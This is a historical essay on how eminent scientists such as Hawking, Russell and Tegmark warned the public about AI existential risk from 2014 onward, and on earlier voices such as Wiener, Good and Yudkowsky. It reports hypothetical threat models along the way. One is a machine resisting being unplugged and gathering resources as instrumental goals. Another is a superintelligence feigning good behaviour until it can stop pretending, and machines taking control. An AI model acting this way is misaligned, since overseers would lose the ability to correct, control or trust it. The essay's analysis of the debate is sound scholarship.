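# Eminent Scientists as Public Voices on AI Risk since 2014

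## Who warned about AI before 2014

Since 2014 several eminent scientists have warned publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or leave it permanently worse off. The best known are the physicist Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the spring of 2014 Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in an op-ed that the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last great event. The op-ed ran in The Huffington Post and then in The Independent.

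All four were establishment scientists, whose standing came from recognised institutions, prizes or textbooks and not from work on AI risk. Hawking was famous for his work on black holes, and Russell had co-written the textbook from which many AI students learned the subject. Before 2014, most people who publicly warned about AI had no such standing. They were inventors, software engineers and self-taught theorists, and many of them expected an event they called the technological singularity.

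### Five terms

The technological singularity is a point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can predict the future beyond it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge did most to spread the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of progress approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge meant the creation of minds greater than human.

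In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion, the usual explanation of how machines would come to surpass people. A machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. An explosion would be in its early stages if a program spent a month writing an improved version of itself and its successor needed only a week for the next improvement.

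A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was not one because it could only play chess. A superintelligence would also surpass the best engineers, lawyers and generals at their own work.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include a plague that kills everyone and a world dictatorship that never ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in a 2002 essay, and critics still complain that it is too broad. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a hostile survey of speculation about AI, that Bostrom counted a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. That would put a fair and sustainable society that stopped inventing things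 in the same category as a nuclear holocaust.

The last term, instrumental goal, means something useful for almost any final goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A machine whose only task is to prove a theorem would do better with more computers and would fail if somebody unplugged it, so it has a reason to get more computers and to stop people from unplugging it, although nobody asked it to do either.

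### Turing, Wiener and Good

Establishment scientists were warning about AI long before 2014. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk, Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He expected intellectuals to resist the idea of thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. The talk was published only after his death.

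Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), had a far larger audience. He published his worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which appeared in *Science*, one of the most prestigious scientific journals. His example was a machine that learns to play war games. If the rules for victory differ from what the country really wants, the machine may, without being hostile, win on points at the cost of every interest the country has, including its survival. He compared this to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it.

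Good is harder to classify. Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, which is close to the opposite of a warning. He also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo, in an article on Good, remarked that discussions of the singularity rarely leave out the line about the last invention. They often leave out the condition, though. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds Good already discussing in 1959 the need to give such machines goals friendly to humans.

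None of these three built an organisation around the worry, and later generations partly forgot what they had written. A contributor to LessWrong, the online forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, came across Wiener's 1960 article and was struck by how much of it matched the forum's discussions. The contributor wrote it up in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*. Yudkowsky's circle was one of several that publicly warned about AI after 2000. These circles agreed that the subject was important but disagreed about almost everything else.

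### Promise and warning, 2000 to 2013

Ray Kurzweil mainly promised benefits from AI, though he acknowledged its dangers. He had made his name as an inventor, notably of the first reading machine for the blind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that people would merge with their machines and come close to immortality. He put humanity's odds of getting through the dangers at better than even, and joked that people had always accused him of optimism. Those odds still allowed for a very large chance of disaster, but readers came away with the promise of immortality.

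One of those readers was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who met Kurzweil in autumn 1998 and left with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that the book alarmed him and that he thought Kurzweil had understated the chance of a bad outcome. He also read Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to replace humans eventually, as placental mammals had driven out most of South America's marsupials.

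Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology shared the danger of self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single robot or engineered organism could become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could cause mass destruction. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts possible. He rejected escape into space and defensive shields as remedies, which left what he called relinquishment, an agreement to give up certain lines of research. He modelled it on the American decision to abandon biological weapons and on the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons.

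Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its members were singularitarians, in the sense that they expected a singularity, thought it could go well or badly, and worked to influence the outcome. They did not share Kurzweil's confidence or support the ban Joy wanted. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave the institute's case in a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They dismissed robot rebellion as science fiction. They worried about a superintelligent machine that had other uses for the energy and materials people need to live, and that might imitate good behaviour until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

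They were more careful about the speed of an intelligence explosion than their reputation would suggest. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. They leaned towards a fast explosion because they thought software, not hardware, was holding the field back. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They admitted to knowing little about dates, since nobody knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence and the founders of the field had underestimated the difficulty in 1956. But they argued that the stakes justified preparing for an early arrival.

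They disagreed with Joy, arguing that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI offered huge benefits and a competitive advantage to whoever had it. They proposed instead a research programme called "Friendly AI", to design machines whose benevolent motives would survive repeated self-modification. Yudkowsky had already made the argument at greater length in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume from Oxford University Press that had circulated in draft as Yudkowsky (2006). The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, annual conferences where it hoped to attract outside researchers.

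People who warned about AI used much the same vocabulary as those who promised benefits from it, and the Singularity Institute also shared much of their hope. Yudkowsky and his colleagues there wrote of eradicating disease, averting nuclear risks and living richer lives. Outsiders needed some effort to distinguish the institute, which warned about AI, from Singularity University, which in the summer of 2009 began training a "cadre" to help society cope with the future Kurzweil predicted.

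### How computer scientists and the press received them

Six months after Joy's essay appeared, Dixon (2000, *Manifest Technology*) described it in a New Jersey paper as a "controversial cover story", under a headline that presented a choice between *Star Trek* and *Terminator*. Joy's peers were calmer. His friend Danny Hillis, who had built one of the most powerful parallel supercomputers, told him over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Others told Joy that his arguments were not new and that universities had many bioethicists who studied such issues full time.

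The fullest record of what AI researchers thought dates from 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. In the terms of reference, AAAI asked panellists to consider the prospect of machines reaching or surpassing human intelligence, and in its announcement it promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five panel members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, but not Russell or anyone from the Singularity Institute.

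After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had agreed in 1975 on how to handle recombinant DNA. One subgroup discussed long-term concerns, another looked at near-term problems such as privacy and AI-assisted crime, and a third dealt with ethics and law.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the panel's interim report, its chairs Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The first subgroup suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to shorter-term problems. The chairs wrote that biologists in 1975 had to act at once because gene-splicing had moved so fast, whereas AI scientists openly called the pace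 of their own field somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought any urgency was a perception among non-experts, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's book and the forthcoming film as an example.

The panellists did agree that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that others could study its likelihood. The Singularity Institute was asking for something similar. But in the report, Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil for the utopian view and traced the fear of catastrophe to novels and films. They mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor his institute, which had spent a decade on the argument for catastrophe. This suggests that Yudkowsky and the institute were much less visible than Kurzweil, at least to computer scientists.

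The press covered the meeting before the chairs had published anything. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) had a headline more alarming than its contents. The reporter found that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of centralised superintelligence and were more concerned with autonomous weapons, criminals and lost jobs. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon said that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil far off in their predictions, and that the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about the data that companies and governments collect on people's lives. Horvitz said he had felt that the society needed to make a statement because "technologists are replacing religion," and their ideas reminded him of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

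*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) credits the 2009 panel as the origin of the study. Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk some five years after the panel, that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the talk, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this to technical progress: after fifty years, machines were starting to see and hear, thanks to neural networks that many researchers had given up on. Opinion inside the field was therefore already shifting in 2014 for reasons unrelated to Hawking.

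### Why an outsider's warning was easy to dismiss

Judging by these records, the people who warned about AI were held back partly by the people and ideas they were associated with. Most people knew "singularity" as Kurzweil's word and connected it with immortality. A commentary printed with the reprint of the panel's findings, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012), observed that talk about the singularity was "only in part about avoiding disaster" and that most people would join in for happy reasons. Those associations made the term difficult to use in a warning. The institute also published its 2010 argument itself, and Yudkowsky had neither a degree nor a university post.

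Joy had a distinguished career in computing, but he admitted that he entered the debate as a generalist, and people told him that experts had already said it all. Outsiders could thus be dismissed for making familiar claims as well as wild ones.

Neither reply addresses the argument. Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to tell the public why they were comfortable, yet their interim report gives very little reason beyond the slow pace of the field. Given the evidence in 2009, that was a fair reason to doubt that anything was close, but a weaker reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen at all.

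The line between insiders and outsiders was also unclear. Moravec had a senior post in robotics, Bostrom worked at Oxford, and by 2012 Rees had helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. But a newspaper reader cannot check an argument about self-improving software, and has to go by who is making it.

Borrowed prestige is the credibility a claim gains from the general standing of the person who makes it. When a famous cosmologist says that machines may escape human control, editors print it because of his work in cosmology. How much of the prestige is borrowed depends on the speaker. Russell's knowledge of AI is directly relevant, though nobody has experience of a superintelligence. Sociologists have been somewhat suspicious of the practice. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with 25 British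 AI specialists, Galanos (2023) complains that few specialists took part in the debates that shaped public opinion and policy, and that influential figures with no technical background in AI set the tone, utopian or apocalyptic. By that standard, Hawking and Yudkowsky were equally outsiders.

Two questions follow about the years after 2014. The first is whether eminent scientists pushed the earlier singularitarian spokespeople out of public view. Headlines for Hawking would not establish this without evidence that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute had been publicly prominent and lost that prominence because of the scientists. The second is whether the scientists changed the arguments that the public heard, or were more respectable advocates of a case that Wiener had sketched in 1960 and the institute had published in 2010.

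## The op-ed of April and May 2014

The idea for the op-ed came up at a meeting at Max Tegmark's house on 15 March 2014. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was starting a non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), with his wife Meia, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to discuss what it should do. Tegmark (2017) recalled in *Life 3.0* that they thought biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but agreed that the first major goal should be to make research on AI safety mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and Tegmark's colleague at MIT, suggested starting with an op-ed that would make the issue harder to ignore.

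Tegmark recruited the other two authors. Hawking was a fellow physicist, but Tegmark did not meet Russell in person until June, in a Paris café, after both printings of the article. Tegmark mentions many rounds of editing but does not say who wrote the first draft. He is the most likely candidate, since he organised the project and posted the article on his own blog account. At least one reader guessed in 2014 that he had written it, because it resembled an earlier piece of his.

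Tegmark's account of his motives does not suggest that he wanted the scientists to displace the earlier spokespeople. He wrote that over the previous decade, a handful of independent thinkers who were not professional AI researchers, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Michael Vassar, had done most of the work on AI risk. Their work had little effect on most AI researchers, who tended to concentrate on making their systems more intelligent and not on the long-term consequences. Some researchers he knew were worried too, he said, but many kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. He wanted the whole field to join the conversation.

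The op-ed's first sentence mentions the film *Transcendence*, which was released in American cinemas that April. The film probably did not prompt the article, since Tegmark leaves it out of his account and the meeting took place a month before its release. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, however, stated that the film had certainly got Hawking thinking.

In the film, Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher whom anti-technology terrorists poison. His wife uploads his brain to the internet, creating a superintelligent machine. In *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), a segment of the American radio programme Science Friday, Russell discussed the film with Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Both thought the science was absurd but the worry was real. Koch pointed out that nobody could yet accurately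 simulate even a worm with 302 nerve cells.

### From The Huffington Post to The Independent

The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the article despite Hawking's name, according to Tegmark, who posted it on his Huffington Post account instead. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, wrote back that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at the top of the front page. It ran there on the film's opening weekend as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014).

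On 1 May the article appeared again, in The Independent, under a headline that began *Stephen Hawking*. His name was followed by a remark about the film and the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?", all in quotation marks, as if he had said it. Neither version of the article contains that sentence. A line under the headline credited a group of leading scientists, but the photograph's caption again mentioned only Hawking. The byline lists Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) in alphabetical order, which happened to put the most famous of them first. A blogger who reposted the April text on 21 May as *Beware of Super Machines* (2014) added Hawking's name to the heading and misspelt it "Steven".

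Martin Rees did not sign the op-ed, although its authors recommended the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he had co-founded.

The two texts are otherwise nearly identical. "Our worst mistake ever" became "our worst mistake in history". The message that aliens send near the end is a text message in the April version and just a message in the May version. The Independent's version also corrects the name of CSER and omits the word "small" from the description of the institutes. In April the op-ed addressed "scientists, industrialists and generals" along with everybody else, and in May it addressed simply "all of us".

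Cutting "for example" from the sentence about autonomous weapons did improve the logic. In the April version, that sentence comes straight after the warning that AI might be the last event in human history. Read literally, the phrase makes the weapons an example of how history might end, which was surely unintended.

None of these changes affects the argument, but they help identify which version people had read. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the sentence with "small" in it, and CSER used the April title. The blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* (2014) also quoted the April text, on 22 April. Journalists used the May version. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* and The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'* both use The Independent's wording in their headlines. TechRadar named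 The Independent as its source, as did the trade magazine Electronic Design in *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*.

Tegmark credits the Huffington Post front page with starting a wave of coverage that lasted the rest of the year, and does not mention The Independent. But the April printing seems to have reached mainly bloggers and people already working on the subject, while reporters picked up the story once a newspaper had led with Hawking's name. A few articles are a small sample, though, and an editor in London may well have noticed the piece because of its success in America.

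### What the four authors argued

The article is just over five hundred words long. The authors began by acknowledging that a Hollywood film makes it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but warned that doing so could be a terrible mistake. Their first reason was the pace of research. They listed self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and attributed these to an arms race in information technology, unprecedented investment and increasingly mature theory.

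Five years earlier, Horvitz and Selman's panel of AI researchers had cited the field's slow progress as a reason for calm, and the op-ed reversed that premise. Its examples do not fully support the claim, however, because each system did a narrow range of tasks, and a better quiz player is not obviously a step towards a machine that can do everything. The op-ed did not mention neural networks, which Selman said had changed his colleagues' minds.

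They wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might bring benefits nobody can predict, and most people would put an end to war, disease and poverty high on their list. They said success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. Reporters went on to quote the next line, which warned that it might also be the last unless people learn how to avoid the risks.

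That line resembles Good's remark about the last invention, but the four authors meant that humanity might not survive. Good meant that the machine would do all the inventing from then on, and according to Gizmodo, he thought of it as an inescapable and beneficial milestone.

They then discussed the risks from the nearest to the most distant. They wrote that armed forces were considering weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch supported a treaty to ban such weapons. In the medium term, they wrote, AI might bring both great wealth and great dislocation, and they cited *The Second Machine Age*, a book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. They then turned to machines that surpass people.

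The order probably made the article more persuasive, because a reader who had never taken superintelligence seriously would first meet two worries that respectable organisations and economists already shared. But neither is evidence for the contested worry about superintelligence. The danger from autonomous weapons, for example, and the problem of controlling a machine smarter than a person could each exist without the other.

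The authors began their discussion of the long term by arguing that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than those in a human brain. This is correct, and it answers anyone who thinks human intelligence is the maximum. They also wrote that there are "no fundamental limits" to what can be achieved, which is too strong, because physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Those limits are far above the brain's capacity, so the error does little harm. The larger problem is that saying something is possible in principle is a very weak claim. No law of physics forbids a city on Mars, but that doesn't establish whether or when people will build one.

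The op-ed gave Good's argument as its reason to worry about the possibility of superhuman AI. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, triggering what Vinge called a singularity and Depp's character calls transcendence. The op-ed said only that an explosive transition was "possible". It did not discuss whether improvements might get harder to find, an objection that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had at least considered in 2010.

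They also took the word "singularity" from Vinge and did not mention Kurzweil, its best-known user. Leaving him out was sensible given what most people associated with him, whether or not it was deliberate.

They then asked readers to imagine such a machine outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that nobody understands. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anybody can. This sentence is the op-ed's clearest link between the familiar risks and the unfamiliar one.

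Near its end, the op-ed compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. People would probably not just reply that they would leave the lights on, it argued, yet that was more or less how they were treating AI. It added that little serious research was being done outside a few non-profit institutes, and that everyone should ask what they could do now to get the benefits and avoid the risks.

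The demand was mild. In 2000, Joy had wanted people to give up whole lines of research. The four authors did not ask for a ban on advanced AI or for slower development, and anybody working in the field could have agreed to what they did ask for. This was a sensible choice if the aim was to bring in AI researchers who feared being called technophobes.

The authors' expertise covered some of these steps much better than others. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists, so they could speak with authority about whether physical law permits minds better than brains, as Russell could about the state of AI research. None of them had special knowledge of how fast a machine might improve itself, and nobody else knew much about it either. Few physicists would dispute the step about physical law, so for readers who trusted the article because of Hawking, his prestige mattered most in the second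 half of the argument, where his work on black holes was no guide.

### The missing premise

Stripped down, the long-term part of the article runs as follows:

1. Nothing in physics rules out machines that think better than people.
2. Such machines could improve themselves until they were far ahead.
3. They could then beat people at finance, research, politics and weapons design.
4. People might be unable to control them.
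5. So the creation of AI might be the last event in human history.

The conclusion does not follow from the four claims above it. A small child cannot control its mother, who can outwit it at everything, but it is safe because she wants it to be. The missing premise is that an uncontrolled machine would do something people could not survive, and the op-ed never explains why a machine built by people would have goals that conflict with theirs. A sceptic could accept every numbered claim except the last and reply that a machine will do what its makers designed it to do.

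The authors could reply that they wrote only "might". If nobody knows what a superintelligent machine would want, it might want something terrible, and with stakes this high the possibility alone may justify some research. That defence is good enough for their modest request, but readers still can't tell from it whether the danger is likely or merely conceivable.

Wiener's war-game machine and the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper had already shown how a machine could do terrible harm without hostility. The op-ed could have explained this in a single sentence about instrumental goals. Russell must have known at least some of the earlier work, since the third edition of his textbook discusses Friendly AI and mentions Yudkowsky. The op-ed was the most widely noticed statement of the case so far, but it explained this point less fully than Wiener and the institute had.

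The comparison with aliens partly hides the gap. Aliens would arrive with purposes of their own, so the reader assumes a possible conflict without needing an argument for it. But people choose a machine's purposes, or at least try to, and the hard question is how that could go wrong. The film has the same effect as the aliens, because an uploaded human brings his own wishes with him.

In interviews that May, Russell compared AI to a nuclear chain reaction. He told The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014) that AI needed the same control as the reaction, which physicists had to keep from becoming an explosion. Unlike aliens, a chain reaction has no purposes, so the danger in this comparison is a process that its makers can no longer control. Russell said he worried that people would find it very hard to predict or control what a much smarter system would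 do. This comes closer to explaining the danger than the comparison with aliens does, but unpredictable behaviour need not be harmful. He later supplied the missing premise with his argument about wrong objectives. World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes a short version of that argument from Hawking's last book, published after his death, which says that the real risk "isn't malice, but competence".

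Other people supplied the missing explanation themselves. The blogger who wrote about taking Skynet seriously meant the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The headline in The World was about conscious machines, although Russell said in the same piece that nobody he knew in AI was seriously trying to build one. He said that if somebody gave him a trillion dollars to do it, he would give the money back, because nobody has any idea what consciousness is. The op-ed does not mention consciousness, but an audience that has not been told why a machine would harm people is likely to assume that it must first become conscious and turn against them.

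### The institutes they recommended

The article shows little sign that eminent scientists were displacing earlier voices on AI risk in the spring of 2014. It credited the central argument to Good and the word "singularity" to Vinge, and it listed four institutes where people did serious research: CSER at Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (directed by Bostrom), MIRI (Yudkowsky's institute) and FLI. TechRadar, a gadget website, repeated all four names under a headline about Hawking. But the article did not name Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so readers would have had to look up the institutes to find them.

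The four scientists were also recommending their own organisations. Tegmark had just founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Hawking was a founding member of its scientific advisory board, according to the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted on 6 May. McAfee, whose book the op-ed cited on jobs, joined Wilczek on the panel at FLI's launch event later that month (Future of Life Institute, 2014).

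The notes about the authors in The Huffington Post and The Independent listed their professorships, prizes and books but mentioned neither institute, so a reader would have taken the article as a verdict by four eminent outsiders. The authors' ties to the institutes do not make the recommendation wrong. So few people worked on the problem that almost anyone well informed about it would have had some connection with one of the institutes, and CSER openly advertised the ties. But the authors' eminence was in physics and computer science, and the institutes they listed came from a small network to which they already belonged.

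### First reactions

The institutes quickly used the publicity. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* introduced Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as "CSER advisors" and called the risks very plausible. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the four scientists had cited its work. They had only named the institute, but the mistake shows how much a mention from Hawking mattered to an organisation of that size.

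io9, a website about science and science fiction, had been covering superintelligence for some time and was pleased that "such a high profile scientist" understood the issue and was spreading the word. Its writer named the other three authors after introducing Hawking as the world's most famous physicist. TechRadar was more light-hearted and suggested setting Siri, Cortana and Google Now against one another. Its reporter also made the claim stronger. He wrote that the authors thought computers more powerful than the human brain were likely to arrive in "the coming decades". They had used that phrase to predict that future achievements would outshine Siri and self-driving cars, and had given no date for a machine that outdoes the brain. The authors' hedges thus began to disappear almost at once.

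Readers of the forum Yudkowsky had founded knew the subject best, and their reactions were mixed. One called the article the biggest endorsement the cause had received but said it contained nothing new. Others wondered whether The Huffington Post, with its celebrity gossip, was a good place for it. Another reader complained that it contained hardly any argument and would not have changed the mind of anyone not already worried. The reply was that it was an argument from authority, and that nobody could expect more from six paragraphs written for a general audience. A few took the alien message literally and debated whether a friendly AI could bargain with the visitors by threatening to use up the solar system's energy.

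Readers who already knew the argument also ranked the authors differently than the newspapers did. Hawking got the headlines, but these readers were more struck that Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had signed. One of them gave little weight to the physicists, who were well outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's name because AI was his subject.

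## Hawking and Rees as public voices

After the op-ed, Stephen Hawking kept warning about AI until a few months before his death nearly four years later. Martin Rees had been writing about threats to civilisation since 2003. Both were Cambridge cosmologists with large public reputations, but they made different arguments. Hawking based his warnings on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, an argument he repeated in several forms. Rees argued that rare disasters deserve more attention than they get, and in recent years he has ranked engineered diseases and network failures well above a machine takeover as threats.

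### The BBC interview of December 2014

On 2 December 2014 Hawking was in London to launch a communication system that Intel had built for him. Motor neurone disease had paralysed him almost completely, and he wrote by moving one muscle in his cheek. According to *Artificial intelligence could spell end of human race*, a newspaper report of the launch, his writing speed had fallen below a word a minute, and the new system doubled it. The British company SwiftKey contributed software that learned from his writing and suggested the next word.

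Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, interviewed Hawking that week. He asked about AI because of SwiftKey's part in Hawking's speech software, as he explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* Hawking's answer was his best-known remark about AI. They also talked about terrorists' use of the internet, online privacy, pornography and Hawking's wish to keep his robotic voice.

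In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He thought it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. The Register (2014) also printed the remark that came before this warning, in which he said that existing, primitive forms of AI had proved very useful.

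Some news reports dropped or changed small words in Hawking's warning. Ingham and Mollard (2014), reporting for the news agency AFP, quoted him as beginning the sentence about the end of the human race with "But I think", which the BBC cut. The Register changed his "would" to "will", so a statement about what would follow if people built such a machine became a forecast. The newspaper that covered the launch reported that Hawking expected technology to become self-aware, although none of the sentences that it or the others quoted mentions self-awareness.

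Hawking's remark about redesign describes Good's intelligence explosion without the technical vocabulary. "On its own" means without needing human help, and "at an ever-increasing rate" makes the process an explosion. If every round of improvement took ten years, people might have time to react. Biological evolution is so slow by comparison that human brains would hardly change during the process. Ten months later, Hawking described the same process to a Reddit user and called it an intelligence explosion.

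On the BBC, Hawking described an intelligence explosion to a mass audience without using that term or "singularity", and without naming Good or Kurzweil. Horvitz and Selman's panel had been sceptical in 2009 of the same idea as presented in Kurzweil's book. Hawking's version lacked the associations that had made the idea easy to dismiss.

Hawking did not explain why being superseded should mean the end of the human race. Cars superseded horses without making them extinct. His talk of evolution and competition suggests two species fighting over the same territory, and a listener who pictures that will not notice the missing step. But a machine has no ancestors that fought for territory, and in his sixty words Hawking gave no reason why it would start.

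The people the BBC asked to respond did not press this point. Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, believed that people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he conceded most of Hawking's claim when he said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. Ben Medlock, SwiftKey's co-founder, welcomed Hawking's intervention and advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt", though Hawking had not called it imminent.

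In *Rory Cellan-Jones* (2021), an oral history by Archives of IT, Cellan-Jones recalled that after his interview with Hawking, people who knew more about AI than Hawking had called the warning slightly hysterical, and he had more or less agreed. Stuart Russell later made him less sure, and Cellan-Jones pointed out that AI was very much Russell's field. A speaker in Parliament quoted Hawking on AI as late as 2025.

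### The talk at Google's conference

Hawking made his case at greater length in May 2015, at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London. Tech Monitor reported that the other guests included the novelist Douglas Coupland and David and Victoria Beckham. In *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) called the talk a brief history of intelligence. A transcript later appeared as *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021).

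He began with physics. Disorder in the universe always increases, but a small system can become more orderly if it makes its surroundings more disordered, and living things do exactly that. They also process information, which they take in through their senses and turn into action. At some point in 13.8 billion years this processing became so intelligent that some living things were conscious. He then argued that machines could go further:

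1. There is no qualitative difference between the brain of an earthworm and a computer.
2. Because humans evolved from simpler animals, there is no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human one.
3. So computers can in principle match human intelligence, or better it.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. Hawking asserted the first step without defending it, and Koch had said a year earlier that nobody could accurately simulate even a worm. The second step assumes that many small changes cannot add up to a difference in kind, but a child becomes an adult through small changes. The conclusion may well still be true, and the op-ed's point that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain is a safer argument for it.

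Hawking also gave a timescale, which the op-ed had not done. He said computers were likely to overtake people within the next hundred years because their speed and memory had been doubling every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Fifty doublings in a century would make a computer about a million billion times as fast. But speed alone does not give a machine new abilities, and a chess program that ran a million billion times faster would still only play chess. Hawking also needed a reason to think that people would learn how to use the speed, and he did not give one.

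Most of the rest of Hawking's talk repeated the op-ed almost word for word. His references to a text message from aliens and to "small" non-profit institutes show that he used the April version, not the more famous one from The Independent. He included some new material on autonomous weapons, asking whether anyone wanted them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", sold to criminals and terrorists, and what a computer-triggered crash like the 2010 stock-market crash would look like in warfare. He also told the audience that he served on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the op-ed's author notes had not mentioned.

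Hawking probably reused paragraphs because he wrote at two words a minute, so a new speech of a thousand words would have taken him more than eight hours. The reuse also makes his own contribution hard to separate from his collaborators'. The image of a universe waking up and becoming aware of itself also opens the first chapter of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, and the Kalashnikov phrase appeared two months after the talk in an open letter on autonomous weapons published by FLI.

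### Answers on Reddit

Hawking gave his best public explanation of the danger in written answers to users of the discussion site Reddit. They began sending him questions on 27 July 2015, and he chose which to answer. UPI (2015) reported that he took weeks to compose the replies, which appeared in October. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchanges about AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

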